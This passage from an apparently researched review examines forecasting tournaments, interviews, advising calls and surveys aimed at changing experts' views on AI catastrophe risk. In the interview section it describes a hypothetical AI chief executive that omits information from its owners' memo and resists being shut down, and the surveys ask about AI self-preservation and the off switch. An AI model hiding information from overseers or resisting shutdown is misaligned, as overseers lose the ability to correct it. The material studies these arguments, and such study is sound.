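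A question about economic growth shows why a promising crux can fail. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated an almost perfect crux with two invented people, one who gives explosive growth a 1% chance and one who gives it 44%. Both are 90% sure of extinction if it happens and think extinction very unlikely if it doesn't. The real participants disagreed about growth almost as much. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median worried participant gave 43%.

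But the real participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that very powerful AI existed. The worried group split six to five. So settling the question would probably increase the disagreement between many pairs of participants.

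People may not need to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarming. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A safety researcher who wanted this person to support precautions would be wasting time by trying to raise their estimate.

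### Different views of the world

The last hypothesis was that the dispute came from deeper differences that had little to do with AI. The groups started from different assumptions about how fast the world changes and trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous. Blake found the subject hard to debate productively because no one could check the theory by observation or mathematics.

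Differing worldviews seem a plausible cause of the dispute, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the other hypotheses. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the worldviews from what people wrote during the dispute, so they may partly describe the disagreement rather than explain it. The institute also noticed that the sceptics answered more emails and met more deadlines, and wondered if they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Nobody has tested either idea on these participants.

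If the sceptics were right about what would persuade them, a safety researcher would do better to show them an experiment than to spend another hour discussing theory. This agrees with the chatbot experiments, in which specific evidence accounted for most of the persuasion.

### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the institute used to check who had been right so far (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

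| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had predicted that an AI would first win Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts had predicted 2030, so both were years out.

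Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts seem to have generally expected faster technological change, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate.

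The accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts was almost unrelated to how worried they were about 2100. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. Many of the short-term questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so they did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

The sceptics' underestimates of AI progress should still weaken their case somewhat. James said he would view the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because AI would need time to become powerful and then more time to kill everyone. If AI is developing faster than he expected, that argument is weaker. But the sceptics also relied on the difficulty of killing every human and on society's ability to respond, and mathematics test scores have little bearing on either.

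More forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will also have answers by then. The institute has left open how much to trust a group's forecasts about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

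## Interviews and advising calls with machine-learning researchers

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's exchanges had agreed to spend weeks or months on the subject, but a busy machine-learning researcher is more likely to give it an hour. In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 such researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and later asked most of them whether anything had changed. Gates went on to found Arkose, which held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025.

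Neither project ran a formal double crux. Gates asked researchers what they thought of particular arguments, but didn't try to find which belief each answer depended on. Arkose mostly gave advice. The results from both projects are therefore evidence about one-on-one conversation in general.

### An AI chief executive

Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the conversations, explains that Gates recruited people by cold email and paid them for their time. Most of the researchers were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, 38 of them were PhD students, and only three were full professors.

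Gates began by asking what excited and worried them about AI. After describing the progress from 2012 to GPT-3, then one of the best language models, Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that it would. Of those, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% a date between 50 and 200 years away. (Some gave more than one answer.)

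To introduce the alignment problem, Gates then asked them to imagine an AI running a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. But nobody knows how to turn all of that into a mathematical goal, so the AI may pursue something slightly different. Gates asked whether they agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

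The other argument supposes that the AI notices its plans failing because people keep shutting it down. If it needs their approval and they decide based on a one-page memo, it can leave things out. Staying switched on helps it achieve whatever goal it has, so nobody has to give it a survival instinct. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and whether that would be dangerous.

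Each argument won agreement from 55 people at some point. But 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 both agreed with it and called it invalid within an hour. They may have changed their minds, or accepted only part of the argument.

Opinions about the future of AI also shifted during the conversations. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AI would never be able to do every job, nine also gave an estimate of when it would. Gates and the analyst Maheen Shermohammed checked four of these cases and found that the estimate came later in the conversation. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on people reporting that they changed their minds, but it can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

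### The commonest objections

Many people who rejected the alignment argument thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. Others expected people to test the systems and add safeguards before releasing them, or thought designers would choose better goals. Some said alignment didn't need to be perfect, or that humans also have goals that conflict with other people's and society still functions. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers wouldn't give an AI a goal that produced such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

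Most of these objections are about how people would respond to the danger, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also relied on society's ability to respond. A clearer explanation of why the AI might hide information from its owners is unlikely to help someone who thinks this way. They need a reason to think developers might not fix the problem in time. Gates and Shermohammed suggest telling such people how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the companies building the systems.

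Another 17 people were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

We can't tell how many of these objections were cruxes, because someone who gave one up might have had another ready. But accepting the alignment argument doesn't seem to have been a crux for wanting to work on the problem. Among people who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, almost the same proportion as among those who didn't accept it (four of 13).

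The comparison is weaker than it looks because Gates tended not to ask about alignment research when someone had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 may have been unusually open-minded. Still, the interested people's explanations support the same conclusion. They wanted to learn more and to have a specific technical problem that suited their skills, or some incentive to work on one. Those who weren't interested often said they had other priorities or weren't the right person.

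### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask for permission to publish their interview transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed. The email also asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

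Only four people didn't reply, so missing answers can hardly have distorted the results. If all four had answered no, the figures would be 49% and 14%. The small sample matters more. Even if the 82 were typical of researchers who would agree to such an interview, the share who take some action could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%.

Politeness may have raised both figures, since people were replying to Gates, who had interviewed and paid them. But about half said their beliefs hadn't changed in any lasting way, and 85% said they had done nothing new, so most were willing to give a disappointing answer.

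A bigger problem is that a "lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean many things, such as becoming less worried or simply learning that serious people hold these views. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument, 21 reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would still be a mistake to read the overall 51% as the share of people Gates persuaded.

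"New actions" is vague too. Some of those who answered no added comments that mentioned projects and decisions, so they at least seem to have taken the question to mean something more substantial than reading an article.

Without a control group, we have to rely on the researchers' own judgement of what the interview caused. People often misjudge what influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that the position of a pair of stockings had affected their choice. A researcher who started a safety project in May might credit an interview in February when a colleague's suggestion had mattered more. Another might forget that an idea came from the interview and say it had no effect.

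Politeness and poor memory could affect both percentages, so the gap between them is easier to trust than either one. More than three times as many people said their beliefs had changed as said their work had changed.

### Who was affected

Interviewees' own reports at the time were the best predictor of an effect months later. Gates asked some of them whether they had changed their mind on anything during the interview. Of the 58 whose answers were recorded, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers.

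The 24 are 41% of those who answered, but that figure is too high for the whole group. Gates added the question partway through the project and avoided asking people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If nobody else had changed their mind, the figure for the whole group would be 25%.

People who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. The correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the 19 who had said no and later replied to the email, seven reported a lasting effect and none reported a new action. Gates therefore recommends asking the question at the end of a conversation.

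Some people may be more inclined to say yes, which would produce a correlation even if the interview had no effect. But the five-month gap rules out the explanation that people were still excited by an argument they had just heard.

Neither people's expectations about when advanced AI would arrive nor their sympathy for the arguments usefully predicted the effects. Nine of the 47 people who accepted the alignment argument took a new action, compared with three of the other 35. The pattern was reversed for the shutdown argument, with five of the 46 who accepted it taking a new action, compared with seven of the other 36. Because only 12 people took a new action, Gates could have detected only a very strong predictor, so either factor might still matter a little.

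None of the 12 people who acted had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said they weren't interested, and the other five had no clear answer on record. Of the people who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none had done anything new.

This could be a coincidence. If interest made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all seven actions would come from the 28 people who had said no rather than the 11 who were interested. Gates also suspects that people took the question about alignment research to be about whether they were free to change topics. Someone who wasn't free to do so could still tell a colleague about the problem or make a different decision about an existing project. An organiser who follows up only with people who sounded keen may therefore miss some who go on to act.

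Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview. This fits the survey at the Harvard event, where people who already knew a lot about the subject changed their views least. But one person, who wasn't the interviewer, did most of the sorting of conversations into categories, and nobody checked all of it. Gates and Shermohammed also compared a large number of variables, some of which would appear related by chance. The follow-up email results don't have these problems, because people answered yes or no themselves.

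Both the interviews and the follow-up took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the researchers didn't know how far AI had come, so the interviews may have affected them partly because they learned things that everyone in the field would know today. The most common kind of reason for thinking that AI would never be able to do every job was "I can't see it happening from where we are now", which must be harder to defend today than it was in 2022. A similar interview today might have less effect because researchers would learn less from it, or it might have more because the danger would seem less remote.

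The results may also depend on Gates as the interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suspects that an interviewer has to seem like something of an insider, and thinks it helped to be friendly, know the arguments well and have a post at Stanford.

### Arkose's calls

Arkose's calls were mainly for mid-career people. Its *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited professors, PhD students and people in industry to request 30 to 45 minutes of personalised advice. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one.

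On a call, Arkose explained why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and discussed safety research related to the person's own work. It suggested jobs, grants or courses, and could later introduce the person to one of about 40 experts. It also checked on the progress of 114 people who had set themselves goals. Gates's interviewees had said they would need to know more and have a specific problem to work on, and Arkose offered roughly that.

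Arkose often stressed to academics that AI safety was a legitimate field whose researchers could publish at top conferences and get funding. A professor who already thinks the risks are serious may need to hear this more than another argument about them.

Of the 311 calls, 179 came from cold emails to people with papers at leading conferences. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded, so it must have sent nearly 8,000 emails to arrange those calls. The calls might achieve much less with the other 97.7% than with people who answer such an email.

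By Arkose's assessment, 46% of the people it reached by email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Even after ChatGPT's release, Arkose could still find many machine-learning researchers who were new to the subject. Its other calls were with people who had been referred or had applied, and they generally knew more.

### From 78% to 41%

Arkose asked people for feedback immediately after their first call, and 52% gave it. In its closing statement, Arkose reported that 78% of respondents said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call had no effect on anyone who didn't respond, the share falls to about 41% (0.52 × 0.78), or roughly 126 of the 311 people asked.

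This assumption is deliberately harsh, since some busy people must have found the call useful and ignored the form. If everyone who didn't fill in the form had found the call useful, the share would be 89%. The real figure is probably closer to the bottom of that range, because people who got nothing out of a call have less reason to fill in the form.

How much acceleration people meant also matters. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* gives answers from 86 people. Arkose had held 161 calls at that point.

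| Effect people expected | Share of the 86 who answered | Share of all 161 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months' acceleration | 62% | 33% |
| 3 to 12 months' acceleration | 14% | 7% |
| A significant change of direction | 3% | 2% |
| Any other answer | 21% | 11% |
| No feedback | – | 47% |

About 9% of the calls led someone to expect more than three months' acceleration or a significant change of direction. Arkose asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement, and they answered before they had time to act, so the figure may overstate how many followed through.

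"Acceleration" is also an awkward measure for people new to the subject. Someone already planning to move into AI safety can sensibly say that a call saved them two months, but someone who had never heard of the field can't easily say when, if ever, they would otherwise have joined it.

Arkose sent another form six months after a call, which should have provided better evidence. When Arkose applied for funding after 223 calls, it had 12 replies. Five of those people had applied for jobs because of their call, and three had done research that they otherwise wouldn't have done. Some of the 223 calls were too recent for a follow-up, but 12 replies are far too few to estimate how often calls led to new work. If the three researchers are right about what they would otherwise have done, calls led to new work at least occasionally.

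The introductions to experts had clearer results. Of 14 people who gave feedback on an introduction, nine had spoken to the expert within six weeks, and all nine found the conversation valuable or extremely valuable.

One of Arkose's results gives some evidence that the effect of the 2022 interviews did not depend heavily on Gates's personality or Stanford post. In mid-2024, Victoria Brook, whose background was in medicine and neuroscience, took over from Gates as director and began holding the calls. Of the people who gave feedback, 76% of those who had talked to Brook said the call accelerated their involvement, compared with 79% of those who had talked to Gates. Only 38 people had rated a call with Brook, but if the effect had depended heavily on Gates, it would probably have shrunk by more than three points. However, ratings given straight after a friendly call may be too generous to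 reveal much difference between two competent callers.

### What a call cost, and why Arkose closed

In its funding application, Arkose planned to spend $300,000 a year on at least 300 calls, or about $1,000 a call, including the costs of its website and other programmes. If the calls accelerate 41% of people, that is about $2,400 per person accelerated. The cost is about $11,000 per person who expects more than three months' acceleration or a change of direction.

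The calls so far had probably cost more than that. Arkose had received $693,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly all of it in mid-2023. If it spent all of this and had no other income, each of the 311 calls cost about $2,200, including the organisation's setup costs.

Arkose considered accelerating a senior professional by one to three months "a great outcome". It would be at a cost of $2,400, since a month of a professor's research is worth more than that. But the calculation depends entirely on what people reported just after their calls.

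In its funding application, Arkose described how it might fail. There might not be enough people to contact, and the response rate to its emails had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after the change of director. Arkose thought this was partly because it had written to the most promising people first, and partly because Brook worked on British time while many of the researchers were in America. It also acknowledged that one call might not be enough to persuade researchers to change direction in mid-career, and that AI safety might not be short of researchers.

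In 2025, Arkose asked for another $200,000 to hold between 300 and 800 more calls over a year. Several funders said it came close to meeting their standards, but no major funder paid for it to continue, and it closed. Arkose got little feedback on why they declined, but guessed that they feared a poor call might put senior people off AI safety.

The closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked. Funders could ask Arkose for details it didn't publish, including summaries of especially good and bad calls, so they may have known more than outsiders do. But they may have liked the calls and still preferred to spend the money on something else.

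### Advising with a comparison group

80,000 Hours has advised people on their careers for much longer than Arkose did. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 59 changes of career plan in 2013, up from 14 in 2011. The organisation couldn't say how much of this was due to coaching and how much to its website or events. It admitted that its method of collecting evidence might be biased, and said it might run a randomised trial.

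It doesn't seem to have published one since. According to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 76% of the people it has advised said they changed their plans to something with higher impact, and 95% would recommend the service to a friend. These figures have most of the same weaknesses as Arkose's.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 for the 1,317 calls it held in 2024. The average had stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 every year since 2020, while the number of calls had more than quadrupled. Either the quality of the calls held up very well, or people rate this kind of call at about six almost regardless of its quality.

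The best comparison comes from outside AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find careers that benefit animals, ran a randomised trial of one-hour advising calls similar to those of 80,000 Hours. It invited 68 of its 134 applicants at random and turned the others away. Of those invited, 62 had a call. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and behaviour, and how much good they expected to do.

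The people Animal Advocacy Careers invited reported more career-related actions than the other group. The share who had found a new role in which they expected to help animals was about 10 percentage points higher, and the share who had changed which charities they supported was about 20 points higher. They also expected to have somewhat more impact. But Animal Advocacy Careers found no effect on attitudes, such as views about which causes mattered most.

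This is almost the reverse of Gates's result, in which changed beliefs were much more common than changed actions. The applicants in the trial already cared about animals, and most knew a good deal about effective altruism, so a conversation had less to change in their beliefs. They presumably needed help acting on them. Arkose's better-informed callers were probably in a similar position, and looking for a crux about whether AI is dangerous would waste much of the hour with such people.

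The trial isn't conclusive. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, the effects were about the same size but none was statistically significant. With so few applicants, that could happen even if the calls worked. More people in the control group also failed to answer the second survey, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. For example, the calls would look worse than they were if people who had a call and then did nothing replied out of gratitude, or better if people who were turned away and found a job on their own didn't bother to reply.

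Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn seven to 13 months after they applied, and thought the results were promising. This method avoids missing answers and answers given out of politeness, although a year may be too short for a career change to show. One commenter suggested that someone rate the profiles without knowing who had received a call.

The charity also ran a trial of a nine-week online course. It guessed that calls had slightly larger effects per person but that the course was slightly better value, because it cost about 30% as much per applicant. The two services attracted different people, so the trials can't show which is better. In the chatbot experiments, though, a tailored written message had much of the effect of a conversation.

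### After Arkose

When Arkose closed, one commenter on its announcement said they knew of no other organisation doing the same work. The nearest thing to a successor is probably 80,000 Hours, which by 2025 had made AI its main focus. It had previously relied on applications for its calls, but had begun offering them to people who could contribute to AI safety soon. 80,000 Hours also hired Brook to study the impact of its programmes.

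80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, reports that the organization's advisers aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first three months of 2026. The organization had also released a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that gives careers advice and helps people prepare for a call.

80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advertisement for up to three more advisers, describes a job closer to Gates's interviews than to ordinary careers advice. Most conversations are about AI safety, and the goal is "often to change how someone thinks about a problem". Advisers will talk to people who know their own fields better than the adviser does, and the organisation wants to reach more senior people. It looks for advisers who change their views when they are wrong, as a partner in a double crux should. But an adviser who concluded that AI safety was a poor use of most people's careers would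 be in an awkward position, since most of the calls are about it.

The advertisement also invites applicants to design studies of whether advising works. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024, about seven for every call it held, so it could choose among borderline applicants at random. It could then follow up everyone in both groups on LinkedIn. If a call raised the share of people who had moved into AI safety from 5% to 15%, a trial with 140 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 140 calls would be fewer than half of those its advisers planned for the first quarter of 2026.

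## Surveys of which arguments and contacts moved people

Severin Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with machine-learning researchers, then turned the nine most common into agree-or-disagree statements for the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

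### Which claims divided the experts

The table shows eight of the nine statements. The last three columns give average answers, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
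| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
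| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. An organiser who tried to persuade this group that the risks deserve attention would be arguing for something they already believe.

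Opinions varied most on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted anyone to build it mostly disagreed (1.8). Field thinks experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought we could always turn such an AI off also tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own and that the risks were overstated.

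Whether people could turn off a dangerous AI is a plausible crux, but Field didn't ask what would change anyone's mind. When beliefs are correlated, a survey like this can't show which of them supports the others. Someone might trust the off switch because they think of AI as ordinary software, and if they saw an AI resist being turned off, they might call it a bug.

### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked people how well they knew various ideas. For 63% of them, instrumental convergence was at most a name they had heard. This is the idea behind Gates's shutdown argument, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of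 instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Respondents who knew the safety ideas were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

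The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Knowing the safety ideas was almost unrelated to thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers may also have produced part of the pattern, since they know these terms from their work and presumably chose that work because they were worried. Only about 25 people in the survey knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so a few safety researchers could greatly change the results for that term.

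Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the arguments caused the concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Having friends in AI safety could also make someone both better informed and more worried.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found a similar pattern in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those who had thought more about human-level AI were more likely to see an existential risk and to want society to invest more in safety research. But researchers with five years' experience or less were also more worried than those with more experience, and those who studied at university in North America were more worried than those who studied in Europe or Asia. Studying in North America is unlikely to make someone worried about AI by itself, so whom researchers meet and what people around them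 take seriously probably matter too.

At the Harvard event, by contrast, Kestin and Soares found that people who had heard a lot about AI risk were no more worried before the talk than people who had heard little. But the audience chose to attend and was already far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median estimate was 5%. If the people who had heard little came because they were worried, we wouldn't expect them to be less worried than those who knew the arguments.

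By the end of the event, about an hour later, better-informed people tended to be less worried (a correlation of −0.25), because the newcomers had raised their estimates more. So the relationship between knowledge and concern can depend on who is surveyed and when. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known.

### Liking an argument and being moved by it

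Giving people randomly assigned arguments is a better way to find out whether those arguments cause concern. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. One reading was from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

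People became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. Field suggests that people may have settled worldviews that they find hard to update. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. A simple comparison of scores after two of the readings would have needed a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than most people would expect from reading an article for five minutes.

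Some people said what had put them off. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending trends on a graph, because doing the same for computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

Gates and Collin Burns asked about taste in more detail. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, they had about 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the ratings into a ranking:

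1. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews with researchers, and Sam Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with safety (about equal)
3. John Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment*, and Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (about equal)
4. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
5. Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
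6. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power

Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is written for them by other machine-learning researchers and is more technical and less philosophical. The ranking mostly fits this conclusion, since Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman are all machine-learning researchers, while Carlsmith, who came last, is a philosopher. In written comments, people also said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and speculation. But Christiano, a technical researcher, did poorly, and Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, did well.

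The introductions also differed in what they claimed. One reader of Gates and Burns's post pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, so his piece may have ranked first because it said little that anyone would dispute. Cotra and Carlsmith were among the most direct about the danger. Another reader suggested putting prestigious researchers' names on the unpopular pieces to see whether people would still find them speculative. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be time or money to test it.

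The researchers all went through the introductions in the same order, which may have affected their ratings. They also knew that Gates was running the survey, although Gates said they seemed happy to be critical.

Gates and Burns ranked the pieces but didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. In Field's survey, people found *Of Myths and Moonshine* the most convincing reading, but it didn't make them measurably more worried than the others did. AI Impacts' poll of the public likewise found that how compelling an argument seemed was a poor guide to its effect. An organiser could use Gates and Burns's ranking to choose something a professor will read to the end, but not to predict which piece would affect what the professor works on.

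Several readers argued about whether organisers should choose material this way. One suggested starting with ideas a researcher would readily accept and leaving them to work out the implications over months. Another was alarmed, because the same technique can spread false ideas as easily as true ones. The first replied that they would be happy for sceptics to use it on them, and that suggesting a topic leaves people freer to disagree than pressing a conclusion does. This seems right as long as the organiser is open about where the topic leads, because otherwise the researcher may never hear the claim they would most want to challenge.

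### What people say brought them in

Surveys of people already in the field can show what they believe influenced them. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers in their own words. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results, including these:

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
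| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 2% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 2% |

Personal contact doesn't have a row of its own. Many one-on-one conversations must be hidden in the rows for university groups and conferences, and 80,000 Hours has a website and a podcast as well as advisers. The categories also affect what appears to matter most. Writing looks minor when each author has a separate row, but Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions between them, compared with 82 for university groups. (Some people will have named more than one author.)

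Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations, and the respondents knew that a funder of such organisations was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. More people now come to AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism, so today's newcomers might give quite different answers.

An earlier survey by the same funder did count personal contact. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who were doing or interested in work on the long-term future how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas. Another person was involved in 79 of 217 cases, or 36%. But if a friend had only recommended a book and the respondent had done the rest alone, the analyst usually credited the book, which left about 26% for personal contact. It was still the most common answer, far ahead of school and university classes (4%) and podcasts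 (2%).

These contacts included friends, partners and relatives. Most did not come through organised conversations like Gates's or Arkose's, and no individual had introduced more than two of the respondents. Half the respondents were 20 or younger when they first heard of the ideas, so their answers are weak evidence about how to change the mind of a 45-year-old professor.

Because these surveys leave out everyone who didn't join, the shares also can't show which route works best. Suppose 10,000 people hear about AI safety from a friend and 36 of them enter the field, while 2,000 people read a book about it and 18 enter. Friends would then account for twice as many entrants as the book, even though the book's readers were two and a half times as likely to enter as people who heard from a friend.

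People probably also remember conversations more easily than other influences. Ruth may remember the dinner at which a friend told her she should work on AI safety, but not the dozens of articles and small surprises over the previous three years that made her ready to agree. When someone asks for her main influences, the dinner is easier to name because it was a single event with a particular person. If she had heard the same advice three years earlier, she might have ignored and forgotten it. She could also give conversations too little credit, for example if she remembers a book but not the person who lent it to her.

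### When events do the persuading

Many experts have recently changed their views without anyone arranging a conversation for them. The institute behind the 2022 tournament also runs a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, it asked them to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

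According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level, 11% went down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

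The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, four months of organised argument had barely moved either side. The comparison is loose, because the people and the question were different, and the panellists must have talked to colleagues about AI in the meantime. But the results are what we would expect if sceptics are waiting for evidence, as the superforecasters in the earlier exchanges said they were.

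New evidence arrived during the second survey. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already do tasks of 3.1 hours. Panellists who answered in April couldn't have taken this into account.

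People can expect AI to have a larger effect without being more worried about it. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who had dismissed AI safety because AGI seemed too far off, as 42% of Field's respondents did, might now reconsider, but someone who believes people could simply turn an AI off has no obvious reason to.

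Rapid change like this makes it harder to judge the effect of conversations by following up with people afterwards. If an advising service had called these experts in summer 2025 and asked them the same question the next spring, their average forecast would have gone up even if the calls had done nothing. Many might also have sincerely told the service that its call had started them thinking.

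## First-hand accounts of attempts to change colleagues' minds

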